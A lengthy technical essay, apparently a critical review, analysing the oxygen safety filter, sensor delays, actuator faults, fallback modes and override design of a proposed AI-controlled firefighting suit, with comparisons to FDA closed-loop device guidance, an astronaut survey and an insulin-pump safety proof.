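A correct reading can also arrive too late. Computing adds about a tenth of a second at most, but the gas takes about 20 seconds to mix. Sieber and colleagues expect a cell to register a new gas within five seconds. A filter that relied on raw readings would therefore use figures about 25 seconds old.

The next table compares this delay with the two errors above, for the 4-mole suit at moderate exertion. It gives the highest oxygen fraction a controller could reach by constantly requesting full flow if the filter has no clamp. The delay is modeled as a simple lag with a time constant of 25 seconds.

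| κ per second | Cells one point low | Consumption estimate doubled | Readings 25 seconds behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.5% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.05 | 24.5% | 24.0% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 23.5% | 29% |

No value of κ solves all three problems. Slow readings require a small κ, but a small κ makes a wrong consumption estimate more harmful, because the fraction has to go further past the limit before the filter cancels the surplus. The designer has to reduce the errors or the delay instead of relying on κ.

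Adding the clamp lowers the 29 per cent to about 24.5, and the 24.5 per cent at κ = 0.05 to about 24.1.

The state estimator can also make up for part of the delay by counting the oxygen added since the last reliable reading. But Kingston and Johnston list no sensor for the flow through the oxygen valve, so the estimator has to assume the valve delivered what the controller commanded.

A reading that stops updating is worse than a slow one. If the oxygen reading froze at 21 per cent, the filter would keep permitting 0.24 grams a second, and a faulty controller could raise oxygen to the fire limit in about 20 seconds. The clamp would extend that time to about a minute. Each measurement should therefore include a timestamp, so that the filter can stop relying on it after a few seconds.

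### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to lower the filter's ceiling by as much as the measurement could be wrong. If the cells could read one percentage point low without anyone noticing, the ceiling should be 22.5 per cent instead of 23.5. That is only 1.5 points above ordinary air, so venting would bring the suit to it sooner.

Another option is to replace the consumption estimate with the worst case for each limit. The filter would assume that the wearer is resting when it checks the fire limit and at peak exertion when it checks the oxygen floor. With κ = 0.05 in the 4-mole suit, the filter would then not permit enough flow to match peak consumption when oxygen is above about 22.4 per cent, or moderate consumption when it is above about 23.1 per cent. That restriction seems acceptable in exchange for removing the neural network from the calculation. In the 10-litre loop,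 no flow would satisfy both limits at any oxygen level between the floor and the ceiling unless κ were above about 0.08.

A barrier condition can include both kinds of error directly. The filter requires the condition to hold for every state that the measurements allow:

$$u \le r_{\min} + \kappa n\,\frac{0.235 - \hat x - \varepsilon}{1 - \hat x - \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the largest amount by which the reading could be too low, and r<sub>min</sub> is the lowest plausible consumption. Suppose ε is one point and true consumption could be half the estimate. If the estimate is right, the filter stops allowing the suit to replace everything the wearer consumes when the measured fraction reaches about 22.3 per cent. At typical leak rates, the suit would reach that level in roughly 4 to 13 minutes, compared with 8 to 25 minutes to reach the fire limit.

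The filter could set ε from the estimator's uncertainty, which would keep the margin small when the readings are good. Kingston and Johnston's planner already widens its margins this way, but their filter formula has no such term. The estimator's uncertainty wouldn't reflect the error when two cells agree on the wrong value, so ε also needs a fixed part to cover shared drift.

The necessary size of the fixed part depends on how soon the suit can detect a bad cell. Sieber and colleagues built a rebreather that tests its cells every 120 seconds by blowing gas with a known oxygen content onto them for five seconds. A cell that doesn't show the right value triggers an alarm, even if the others agree with it. They showed the system working on a 45-minute test dive, which is too short to establish how many real failures it would catch.

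Ordinary air would be a convenient test gas for the suit because its oxygen content, 21 per cent, is close to the fire limit. At the flow Sieber and colleagues use, the test would need about 5 litres of air an hour. The suit would have to carry a small extra cylinder and another valve, and the filter would have no valid reading from a cell while it was being tested. Fitting cells of different ages and batches costs almost nothing and would make simultaneous drift less likely, though it wouldn't help with condensation.

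A separate sensor of a different type would make the filter more independent. Divers Alert Network's *Oxygen Sensing in Rebreather Diving* reported in 2017 that the manufacturer Poseidon had begun selling an optical sensor, which measures how oxygen changes the glow of a polymer. It cost $1,495 with its adapter. Richard Pyle, whose team tried it for about 1,000 dive hours, said the galvanic cells were wrong every time the two types disagreed. Pyle is an associate of the engineer whose technology Poseidon had licensed, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence. Kessler, Lucyshyn and colleagues describe a rebreather that combines an optical sensor with automatic tests of its galvanic cells.

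With two types of sensor, the filter needs a rule for when their readings disagree. It could use the higher reading for the fire limit and the lower one for the oxygen floor. But if an optical sensor stuck at 26 per cent, the filter would cut off oxygen injection, and the lower reading would fall until the two limits required opposite commands.

The filter can also check the consumption figure without the network. Rearranging the oxygen formula gives

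$$r = u - \frac{n}{1 - x}\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

A constant error in the cells hardly affects this estimate, because the formula depends mainly on how fast the reading changes. Noise affects it more, especially over short periods. An error of 0.1 points in the measured change shifts the estimate by about 7 per cent of moderate consumption if the filter averages over a minute, and by about 40 per cent if it averages over ten seconds. The estimate is therefore a good way to detect a network that has been wrong for several minutes, but it is too slow for a firefighter who has just started to run.

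Divers Alert Network's *Rebreather Diver Bails Out Due to Frequent Solenoid Firing* describes a near miss in which a diver did a rougher version of this check. At about 100 feet, on a familiar dive, the diver noticed the oxygen valve opening more often than usual, switched to a separate gas supply and ended the dive. The cells turned out to be old and very probably faulty.

The check needs the flow that the valve actually delivered. Sieber and colleagues measure this with a small reservoir that a valve connects to either the tank or the breathing loop, never both at once, so a stuck valve can't let oxygen flow freely. Each cycle delivers 0.1 litres of oxygen at 1 bar, so counting the cycles measures the supply. In the suit, one dose every three seconds would roughly match moderate consumption and raise the oxygen fraction by 0.08 points. The valve would have to operate about 1,200 times an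 hour, which may wear it out sooner.

### Pulses that an average can hide

Friction keeps the oxygen valve from holding low flows steady, so the valve delivers them in pulses. The pulses average out to the flow the filter approved, but each one is much stronger than that flow.

In Kingston and Johnston's worst case, five seconds of full flow, the valve injects 0.156 moles of oxygen into the suit's 4 moles of gas, which raises the fraction by

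$$\frac{0.156}{4.156} \times (1 - 0.21) \approx 0.030$$

These 3.0 percentage points are more than the 2.5 between ordinary air and the fire limit. A filter that checked only the average over a minute would calculate 5 grams a minute, below the clamp's maximum of 6.4.

Kingston and Johnston reply that 3.0 points is an upper bound for unmixed gas. They argue that the fans, at about 300 litres a minute, move all the gas around the loop several times during a five-second pulse and spread the oxygen out. By their own figures, though, the fans move only 25 litres in that time, a quarter of the suit's 100. The calculation already assumes the oxygen is spread evenly through all the gas in the suit, so better mixing can't lower the result. The wearer would consume only about 4 per cent of the added oxygen during the pulse.

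Until the gas mixes, the oxygen fraction is higher in some places than others. The valve adds oxygen just upstream of the fan that returns gas to the helmet and the rest of the suit. At full flow, it adds about 0.8 litres of oxygen a second to 5 litres of circulating gas, so the stream entering the suit is about 32 per cent oxygen. Oxygen cells elsewhere in the loop might not detect the increase until the pulse is over.

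Normal pulses would be far smaller than the worst case. In Kingston and Johnston's example of low demand, the valve opens at full flow for 30 per cent of each three-second period, which adds 0.6 points per pulse. Even that averages 18 grams a minute, about three times what a firefighter uses at peak exertion. A resting wearer needs only about 0.02 grams every three seconds, so at full flow the valve would have to open for 18 milliseconds, which may be too short for it to respond reliably.

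A weaker pulse solves both problems. At 15 per cent of full flow, the valve would open for about 120 milliseconds, and the stream entering the suit would stay below 23 per cent oxygen if the suit held ordinary air. Even if the pulse lasted five seconds by mistake, it would raise the suit's overall oxygen level by less than half a percentage point.

The filter should therefore limit the flow during a pulse and the total oxygen in each pulse, as well as the average flow. It also has to check the signal that opens the valve, because otherwise the software that generates the pulses could introduce an error after the last check. Running the filter every 10 milliseconds instead of once a second would let it end a long pulse early. The oxygen readings wouldn't arrive faster, but the filter doesn't need them to time how long the valve has been open.

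## Planning for the moment when no command is safe

A filter protects the wearer only if it receives a command, can find a safe version of it, and sends that version to hardware that carries it out. Any step can fail while the wearer is still breathing from the suit, so designers have to decide beforehand what the system will do if one does.

### When the controller is silent

If the controller stops sending commands, the fallback has to keep adjusting the oxygen flow. The simplest responses, leaving the valve where it was or closing it, don't work for long. If the valve keeps delivering 3.6 grams a minute after a working firefighter stops to rest, oxygen in the suit rises from 21 per cent to the fire limit in about 75 seconds. If the valve closes, a firefighter doing moderate work reaches the oxygen floor in about three minutes.

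Kingston and Johnston propose three fallbacks. The reinforcement-learning policy takes over if the planner misses its 100-millisecond deadline, though they expect it to need about 50 milliseconds. Fixed-set-point control takes over if "the AI module fails", which they don't define. For cyberattacks, they add a hardened mode that relies only on trusted sensors of the physical equipment. They don't explain how the three would work together.

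The learned policy has the advantage of running in less than a millisecond, and it can adjust oxygen, fan speed and bypass together. Kingston and Johnston present it as a fallback for "truly novel situations", but it seems weakest in those situations. They varied the mission length, exertion, outside temperature and starting supplies during training, but mention no training on torn suits or stuck valves. The policy also uses the same state estimate as the planner, so a fault in the estimator affects both.

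A fixed-set-point controller for oxygen needs little more than an oxygen reading, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly. In the simulations it led to a shorter mission and higher carbon dioxide, but both are acceptable for a firefighter who is already leaving.

The choice should depend on why the planner failed. After one missed deadline, a stored plan would be enough. After several, a watchdog (a separate timer that acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive) could switch to the fixed-set-point controller and sound an alarm.

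The planner can also fail because its problem has no solution. It treats the fire limit as a hard constraint, so if the suit is already above 23.5 per cent oxygen, no plan can satisfy the constraint from the first step. Under the specification, the learned policy would then take over, even though the planner's computer is working normally. Switching controllers can't resolve a conflict between the limits.

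### When the limits contradict each other

Engineers call the filter's calculation infeasible when no available command satisfies every limit. Some systems are designed to avoid this by having a command that keeps them within their limits, but a breathing system has no such command. In *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026), for example, a command of zero keeps a robot where it is, which satisfies every limit as long as none is already broken.

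Weak actuators are a common reason that no command is safe. Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning* that the safety guarantee is lost if the actuators can't keep the system inside its limits. The usual remedy is the smaller safe set described earlier.

A torn suit has a different problem, which a stronger valve wouldn't solve. Let u be the oxygen injected, r the oxygen consumed and v the mixed gas lost through the tear, all in moles per second. At the fire limit, the filter's upper bound from the earlier derivation becomes

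$$u \le r$$

because any surplus of pure oxygen raises the oxygen fraction. But keeping the amount of gas in the suit constant requires

$$u = r + v$$

If the breathing bag is at its minimum volume, u can't be lower than this. No value of u satisfies both conditions while gas is escaping. The lost gas is mostly nitrogen, and the suit carries only oxygen to replace it.

The conflict starts slightly before the suit reaches either limit. Combining the upper bound for fire with the lower bound for the bag shows that a permitted command exists only if

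$$v \le \kappa\left[\,n\,\frac{0.235 - x}{1 - x} + \frac{V - V_{\min}}{25}\,\right]$$

The bracketed expression is the suit's leak budget in moles. The first term is how much lost gas the suit can replace with oxygen before it reaches the fire limit, and the second is how much the bag can shrink. In ordinary air, the first term is equivalent to about 3.2 litres. If the bag holds 5 litres and its minimum is 1.5 litres, the second term adds 3.5 litres.

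Each litre that leaks out uses up roughly a litre of this budget, whatever the controller does. With a leak of 2 litres a minute, the filter runs out of permitted commands after about three minutes if κ = 0.05 per second, and in less than two if κ = 0.01 per second.

Kingston and Johnston want the controller to respond to a slow leak by injecting more oxygen, but their filter would block that response near the fire limit.

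Ordinary venting is less severe because it can stop by itself. If the filter limits injection to what the wearer consumes, the bag shrinks a little, the pressure falls and the exhaust valves close. Then v is zero, so u = r satisfies both limits. A tear can't close, so it leaks as long as the suit has the excess pressure that keeps smoke out.

Venting can still use up the budget over time. Warming the suit's 100 litres of gas by 10 °C expands it by about 3 litres. If the bag is already full, the extra gas escapes. Replacing it with oxygen once the suit cools raises the oxygen fraction from 21 per cent to about the fire limit.

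The most direct remedy would be a small cylinder of compressed air. Without one, the suit eventually crosses a limit whichever commands the filter allows. Replacing the air lost to a leak of 2 litres a minute for 20 minutes takes 40 litres, which weighs less than 50 grams without the cylinder. The same cylinder could supply the test gas for checking the oxygen cells.

### Choosing which limit to break

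One common approach is to relax a limit and charge a penalty for doing so. The filter adds a slack variable δ, which measures how far the command falls short of the barrier condition:

$$\min_{u,\ \delta \ge 0}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{cand}} \rVert^2 + \rho\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} + \kappa h \ge -\delta$$

Here ρ is the size of the penalty. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that a small penalty allows larger relaxations in favour of performance, while a large one makes the filter more conservative. In *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns its barrier from recorded data, the slack stayed close to zero throughout the experiments because the barrier already accounted for the actuators' limits.

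The program now always has an answer, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the answer may not be safe. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) finds that raising the penalty can't eliminate the slack when a robot can't brake hard enough.

The torn suit has the same difficulty. Suppose both limits have been reached, and let a be the flow above the fire bound and b the shortfall below the bag bound. Together they must equal the leak, so a + b = v. If the filter minimises

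$$w_f\,a^2 + w_b\,b^2 \qquad \text{then} \qquad a = \frac{w_b}{w_f + w_b}\,v$$

where w<sub>f</sub> and w<sub>b</sub> are the penalty weights for the fire limit and the bag. Multiplying both weights by a thousand changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. With equal weights, the filter replaces half of the leak. For a leak of 2 litres a minute, the oxygen fraction at first rises by about 0.8 percentage points a minute, while the bag loses a litre a minute. The suit breaks both limits, and a bag at 1.5 litres would be empty in about a minute and a half at that rate.

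The weights can depend on the situation. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) gives high weights to imminent collisions and low ones to distant threats, so the filter relaxes the less urgent limits first. In the suit, the filter could raise the weight on the fire limit when a radiant heat sensor shows that the wearer is close to flames. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), on uncrewed boats, adds slack only to the limits that make the program infeasible. This rule is sensible for life support because the filter might otherwise relax a limit that it could have kept.

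A strict ranking goes further by having the filter satisfy the most important limit first, then come as close as it can to the next without giving up any of the first. If the bag limit ranks above the fire limit, the filter replaces all the leaked gas and lets the oxygen fraction rise. This seems the better order for a firefighter who is away from flames, because an empty bag stops the next breath, while extra oxygen does harm only if something ignites. The better order is less obvious close to flames, with oxygen-rich gas escaping through a tear. Designers should settle it with firefighters before deployment, because no one can weigh it up in the few minutes available.

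Kingston and Johnston do rank some limits for the case where several supplies are critical at once:

1. inspired oxygen of at least 0.16 atmospheres;
2. carbon dioxide of at most 3 per cent;
3. relative humidity of at most 80 per cent;
4. a scrubber temperature of at most 80 °C.

The list settles one earlier conflict, because the scrubber must run hot before carbon dioxide may pass 3 per cent. But it omits the oxygen ceiling and the bag volume, so it doesn't cover the torn suit.

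### The suit's operating modes

The ranking belongs to one of several operating modes in the preprint.

| Mode | Trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | The planner balances safety, comfort and supplies |
| Conservation | Any supply below 25 per cent | Set points move towards minimum safe values; an alert tells the wearer to plan a way out |
| Emergency | Any supply below 10 per cent, or a critical reading in a danger zone | Minimum oxygen flow to maintain 0.16 atmospheres; minimum fan speed; continuous alarm |
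| Cascade failure | Several supplies critical at once | The ranked list applies |
| Degraded | Someone or something "declares" it | Oxygen ceiling rises from 23.5 to 50 per cent; immediate evacuation alarm |

The percentage triggers correspond to very different amounts of time. Ten per cent of the oxygen is 300 grams, which lasts more than 80 minutes at 3.6 grams a minute. Ten per cent of the soda lime lasts about 12 minutes at heavy exertion. The wearer would learn more from triggers based on the minutes remaining.

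Emergency mode also seems to save very little oxygen. Kingston and Johnston note that the wearer's consumption is fixed and that the waste comes from venting. Letting the oxygen fraction fall from 21 to 16.5 per cent gives a one-time saving of about 7 grams, or roughly two minutes' supply, but the wearer then has to walk out of a burning building breathing the lowest oxygen fraction the design allows. Normal oxygen with as little venting as possible would probably be a better emergency setting.

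The minimum fan speed needs a figure as well, which depends on how much carbon dioxide the designer allows in an emergency.

### Who may raise the oxygen ceiling

Degraded mode is one way to resolve the torn-suit conflict. Raising the oxygen ceiling from 23.5 to 50 per cent would let the suit replace a leak of 2 litres a minute for about 21 minutes longer. Raising it to 30 per cent would add a little over four minutes. A designer could raise the ceiling in steps, each lasting only as long as the wearer needs to get out.

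The higher ceiling also removes much of the filter's protection against a faulty controller. With h = 0.50 − x and κ = 0.05, the filter doesn't reduce a full-flow command until the suit's gas is about 41 per cent oxygen. Full flow raises the oxygen level from 23.5 to 50 per cent in about a minute. The clamp on average flow should therefore stay in force in every mode, and it should allow extra flow to replace a leak only if the suit can measure the leak.

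Returning to normal mode is difficult too. Suppose the suit contains 35 per cent oxygen when the oxygen ceiling drops back to 23.5 per cent. The filter closes the valve, and the wearer has to breathe the surplus down. At moderate exertion this takes about eight minutes and removes about 15 litres of gas, far more than the bag can lose. Without a supply of air or nitrogen, the suit cannot in practice return to normal mode until the wearer gets out of it.

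Kingston and Johnston don't specify who declares degraded mode. The mode appears in the planner's constraints, but their example barrier for the filter omits it and uses the normal fire limit of 23.5 per cent. If the filter always enforces that limit, it blocks the commands that degraded mode is meant to allow. If the filter accepts the mode from the planner, a faulty planner can lift its own limit by declaring an emergency.

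The filter, or a separate monitor that engineers have verified to the same standard, should therefore make the change. It could first require two independent signs of a leak, such as a shrinking bag and falling suit pressure, and confirm that its own calculation has no solution. The controller could request the change but not make it.

Even this rule leaves a loophole. A faulty controller could inject too much oxygen until the exhaust valves open, then cut the flow so that the bag shrinks and the pressure falls. The monitor would detect the same signs as in a tear, so it should compare the loss of gas with the recent commands and raise the ceiling only if those commands don't account for the loss.

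The wearer could confirm the change with a large switch that works with gloves on, but carbon dioxide or lack of oxygen may already have impaired their judgement. An officer outside could confirm it by radio, but Kingston and Johnston want external wireless links switched off during deployment unless they are strictly necessary, because an attacker could use them. It might be sensible to let the monitor approve a small, temporary increase automatically and require a person to approve anything larger.

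### When the hardware ignores the command

Suppose the oxygen valve sticks fully open at 1 gram per second, or 0.031 moles. The wearer consumes only about 0.001 moles a second at moderate exertion, so the suit's 4 moles of gas go from 21 per cent oxygen to 23.5 in

$$t = \frac{4}{0.030}\,\ln\frac{1 - 0.21}{1 - 0.235} \approx 4.3 \text{ seconds}$$

In the 10-litre loop it takes less than half a second. The filter can command zero flow, but the command has no effect because the valve downstream no longer responds. The exhaust valves relieve only the pressure, and a full tank would take about 50 minutes to empty.

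The suit needs a separate shut-off valve between the tank and the stuck valve. Its electronics, power and sensors should be independent of the filter's, or one fault could disable both. The shut-off system also has to detect the fault very quickly, and the oxygen cells are too slow. The bag swells by about 0.75 litres a second, but normal breathing moves it at a similar rate, so the two are hard to tell apart. A flow meter just after the stuck valve, which the design lacks, would show the fault directly.

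A passive restrictor, a fixed narrow opening in the oxygen line, would help without needing to detect anything. It could limit the flow to the clamp's maximum of 6.4 grams a minute even if the valve stuck fully open.

If the valve were smaller too, it could deliver low flows more steadily, because its smallest steady flow would be at most about 1 gram a minute instead of 9. But the suit could then no longer replace a large gas loss quickly.

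If the shut-off is closed or the valve sticks closed, the wearer has only the oxygen already in the suit. The suit therefore needs a second oxygen branch with its own valve and shut-off, or a separate breathing set for the way out.

Other actuators need similar protection. If the damper sticks at full bypass, no fan speed can remove carbon dioxide. A mechanical stop could keep the damper from bypassing more than half the flow. With the fans at 400 litres a minute, carbon dioxide would then settle near 0.9 per cent during heavy exertion, which is above the soft limit but leaves time to get out.

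### Fallback in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that control a body function automatically, such as insulin systems and ventilators that adjust oxygen to a patient's readings. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is nonbinding and doesn't cover firefighting suits, but it addresses many of the same problems. It defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because of a detected fault.

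The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe every fallback mode in their applications. They should also define the conditions for entering and leaving each therapeutic mode, and make sure switching between control algorithms doesn't disrupt the treatment. The display should show which mode is active, because a user who is mistaken about the mode may respond wrongly. The preprint's degraded mode is incomplete by this standard because it has no stated conditions for entry or exit.

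The guidance also covers hardware that doesn't carry out commands accurately, such as a pump that delivers a different amount from the one the algorithm set. The FDA notes that some devices may need to monitor the actuator and revert to a fallback when they detect a fault. The guidance contains no specific recommendations about machine learning design, but the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and how they trained it, and to discuss their test plans with the agency.

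The FDA also warns that automation can make people worse at taking over. Users may trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget skills they no longer practise. It therefore wants clinical studies to record how users respond when faults occur and fallback modes begin. A nurse can often take over from a ventilator by hand, but a firefighter crawling through smoke can hardly adjust an oxygen valve precisely, so the suit's fallback has to work with much less human help.

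### What a person should be able to override

A person overriding a filtered system may replace the controller's command with their own, or may bypass the filter as well. Replacing only the command is fairly safe, because the filter still checks the new one. In the F-16 flight tests, for example, the filter corrected a human pilot's commands.

The second is necessary in case the filter fails and blocks the oxygen supply. A mechanical button could release a fixed dose of oxygen without any software. One gram would raise the oxygen fraction by about 0.6 percentage points and cover about 25 seconds of moderate consumption. A built-in delay between doses would limit the damage if the wearer panicked and kept pressing the button.

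Some evidence on what crews want comes from a survey of NASA astronauts and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports the survey, which ran in June and July 2025. Of the 123 people invited, 27 began it and 25 finished. About 63 per cent were analog astronauts, and about 30 per cent had flown in space.

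No respondent preferred fully autonomous AI. Most wanted it to be an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly all wanted human override available at all times. Respondents accepted only minimal risk from AI failures in life support but tolerated more in scientific experiments. Ninety-two per cent wanted the AI to be at least 99 per cent free of errors in at least one of the four scenarios. The scenarios included a failed carbon dioxide scrubber and a punctured hull with falling cabin pressure, the second of which resembles the torn suit.

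Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but the calculation assumes a random sample, and these respondents volunteered. The survey also measured preferences, not how well people use an override. It is reasonable evidence that crews would reject a system they couldn't override, but its exact percentages are uncertain.

The written comments are more useful for design. One respondent wanted the AI "frozen" for flight so it stayed identical to the version on the ground, which conflicts with the plan to keep training the suit's metabolic model during a deployment. Another wanted procedures for working without AI, in case a micrometeorite hit the server and all its backups.

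A third said the acceptable risk depends on whether a person could catch the error in time. By that standard, the suit can't rely on its wearer to stop a stuck oxygen valve, because there are only four seconds to act. A slow leak gives the wearer several minutes, long enough to decide whether to accept a higher oxygen ceiling, provided the alarm sounds early and explains the choice clearly.

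## Proving that the filter holds whatever the controller sends

Nobody can test a learned controller in every situation it might meet. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) say in *Bridging the Gap* that conventional verification would need hundreds of billions of hours of testing, although the study they cite for this is about how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive. If engineers can prove that a safety filter enforces every limit whatever command it receives, they don't need a similar proof for the controller.

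### The argument in steps

The proof follows the system from one control step to the next:

1. At the start, the system is inside every limit, so each barrier h is zero or above.
2. The controller sends a command, which may be sensible, random or hostile.
3. The filter sends the hardware a command that satisfies the barrier condition. The controller's choice influences which permitted command the filter picks, but not which commands are permitted.
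4. The hardware carries out that command, so each h is still zero or above one step later.
5. The new state also allows at least one permitted command, so the filter can repeat the process.

For the step-by-step barrier condition, repeating this k times gives

$$h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k\,h(x_0) \ge 0$$

The candidate command doesn't appear in this result. This is why engineers can replace or retrain the controller without verifying the filter again.

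Engineers still have to check the controller. According to Rowanhill and colleagues, without a filter engineers must verify a full set of properties for the controller and for the vehicle. With a filter, they verify the filter and a simpler set of properties for each of the other two. The controller must also handle everything the limits don't cover. A faulty controller could keep a firefighter at the minimum allowed oxygen level for a whole mission without breaking a limit.

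The argument depends on six assumptions:

- The system starts inside the safe set. This applies again each time the filter restarts.
- Errors in the model and the sensors stay within known bounds, and the filter allows for them.
- At least one available command satisfies every limit at every step.
- The filter always finishes its calculation on time.
- The actuators do what the filter tells them.
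- Nothing else can command the actuators.

Rowanhill and colleagues define a safe control signal as one that, if the hardware carries it out correctly, keeps the system within its limits for as long as the filtered controller has uninterrupted control.

### The suit's "formal guarantees"

Kingston and Johnston write that the filter in their firefighting suit provides "formal guarantees" that no limit-breaking command can reach the hardware. They give the filter's formula and cite earlier research on barrier functions, but their description of the filter contains no theorem or proof for the suit. The table compares the design with the six assumptions.

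| Assumption | What the design provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | Analysis of one deployment with fresh supplies | Easy to meet, but no start-up check |
| Bounded errors | Wider margins in the planner, none in the filter's formula | Open |
| A permitted command exists | Claim that the suit always stays in a safe set | Asserted, and false for a torn suit |
| Punctual calculation | Expected time of under a millisecond | Asserted |
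| Obedient actuators | Pulses for low flows; a warning that valves can stick | Open |
| No path around the filter | Planner and learned policy both send commands through the filter | Established on paper for these two sources only |

The last row is the strongest part of the design, but the formula for the candidate command includes only the planner and the learned policy. It omits the other two fallbacks, fixed-set-point control and the hardened mode for cyberattacks. An engineer could reasonably wire these straight to the valve so that they keep working if the filter's computer fails, and the proof would then not apply in those modes.

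The filter's formula also omits outside disturbances. The preprint's model of the suit has five, including the wearer's work rate and the outside pressure, but the filter predicts the next state from the present state and the command alone. A proof would need the condition to hold for every disturbance d within a stated range:

$$h(f(x,u,d)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x) \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

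For oxygen this correction is small. If the wearer went from rest to peak exertion without the filter detecting it, the oxygen fraction would fall about 0.05 percentage points more in one second than predicted. In a 10-litre loop it would fall about half a percentage point more. A fixed allowance could cover either difference, but the designers have to include it.

The learned metabolic model is a more serious difficulty, and it is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the planner or the policy. If the filter uses the model's estimate of oxygen consumption, the model helps determine which commands are permitted, contrary to step 3. Engineers would have to verify the model or have the filter assume worst-case consumption, as described earlier.

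### A proof that states its conditions

Research on insulin pumps includes a safety proof with explicit conditions. People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so many receive it from a pump. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the body over time, and too much can cause a coma or death. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller meant to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) without knowing when the patient eats.

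Their method is a controller with built-in bounds, so it has no candidate command to check, and the proof doesn't extend to other controllers. But like a filter's proof, the proof relies on the principle that at the edge of the safe range, the system must move back inward even in the worst case.

The model has three quantities: the glucose level, the insulin in the blood, and the insulin action, which is how strongly insulin is removing glucose at that moment. The controller works backwards through them. It uses the glucose level to choose a target for insulin action, then a target for blood insulin that would produce that action, and finally a pump rate between zero and the pump's maximum. Glucose changes at the rate

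$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -S\,(g - g_b) - X g + D$$

where g is the glucose level, g<sub>b</sub> is the patient's resting level, S is how quickly the body returns to that level by itself, X is the insulin action, and D is the glucose arriving from food.

Singh and colleagues prove that glucose stays in range if six conditions hold:

1. At 180 mg/dL, insulin removes glucose faster than the largest allowed meal adds it.
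2. At 70 mg/dL, the body raises glucose faster than leftover insulin action lowers it.
3. Blood insulin can increase insulin action fast enough to follow a rising target.
4. Insulin action fades fast enough to follow a falling target.
5. The pump can deliver insulin fast enough, allowing for what the body clears.
6. The body clears insulin from the blood fast enough once the pump stops.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose glucose has just risen to 180 mg/dL for the first time. The controller then commands its strongest insulin action, and the last four conditions ensure that the actual action is close to the commanded one. By the first condition, glucose must already be falling, so it can't have been rising to the limit. The argument at 70 mg/dL is similar.

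### Insulin that the pump can't take back

The second, fourth and sixth conditions exist because the pump can only add insulin. If it has delivered too much, the controller can only stop the pump and wait for the insulin to wear off. With the average values that Singh and colleagues use, insulin in the blood halves about every 7.5 minutes, and insulin action halves about every 28 minutes if no new insulin replaces it. A controller that waited until glucose reached 70 mg/dL before stopping the pump would be too late.

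The second condition shows how little leftover insulin the patient can tolerate. With S = 0.028 per minute and a resting level of 80 mg/dL, it requires

$$0.028 \times (80 - 70) > 70\,X, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X < 0.004 \text{ per minute}$$

In some of their simulations, Singh and colleagues lower the resting level by up to 10 per cent. At 72 mg/dL the largest safe value of X is 0.0008, a fifth as much, because the body has less tendency to raise its glucose from 70.

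The fourth condition limits how quickly the controller may change its target for insulin action. When little action remains, it fades slowly, so the target must also change slowly. With the same average values, the target can change by less than 0.0001 per minute each minute. If a meal adds 3 mg/dL a minute, the first condition requires an insulin action of about 0.017 per minute at the upper limit, and the target would need nearly three hours to rise that far from zero. The six conditions therefore look hard to satisfy together for ordinary meals.

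Singh and colleagues support their controller with simulations in which glucose stayed in range, but they don't publish numbers showing that it satisfies the theorem's conditions. The simulations are good evidence about the simulated patients. However, a controller can perform well in simulation without meeting those conditions, and then the theorem gives no assurance about a new patient.

The suit has the same problem with oxygen, because the valve can add it but only the wearer's breathing lowers the fraction. A proof for the suit needs an equivalent condition, that the wearer uses oxygen fast enough to offset what is still on its way when the filter closes the valve.

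### When an error exceeds its bound

This system has a sensor only for glucose. The controller estimates blood insulin and insulin action with an extended Kalman filter, the same kind of estimator as in the suit. Singh and colleagues treat three standard deviations of the estimator's error as a hard bound.

The three-standard-deviation bound is a weak point in the proof. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 is larger than that. With a new estimate every five minutes and independent errors, the error in each quantity would exceed its bound about once every 31 hours. Real estimation errors tend to persist from one estimate to the next, so the bound would fail less often but for longer at a time. A brief failure may do no harm, but the theorem's guarantee of safety at all times no longer applies once the bound has failed.

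The estimator also calculates its standard deviations as if its model were right, but the model uses average values for every patient. One of the simulated patients is three times as sensitive to insulin as the average, so the model predicts only a third of the true insulin action from a given amount of blood insulin. Glucose readings can correct part of this error, but the rest may exceed three standard deviations, because those account only for random noise.

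The six conditions don't include the error in the glucose estimate. This matters little at the lower limit, because the controller already commands no insulin below 125 mg/dL. At the upper limit, a reading of 170 when the true level is 180 could make the controller command less than the full insulin action that the proof relies on.

The theorem also applies only to the three-quantity model, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They tried the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 quantities and six virtual patients. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, but with three meals a day it was above 180 for 6.6 per cent of the time on average. Three patients briefly exceeded 180 without eating, so large meals can't be the only cause. The three-quantity model leaves out the delay while insulin passes from under the skin into the blood, which Singh and colleagues plan to add.

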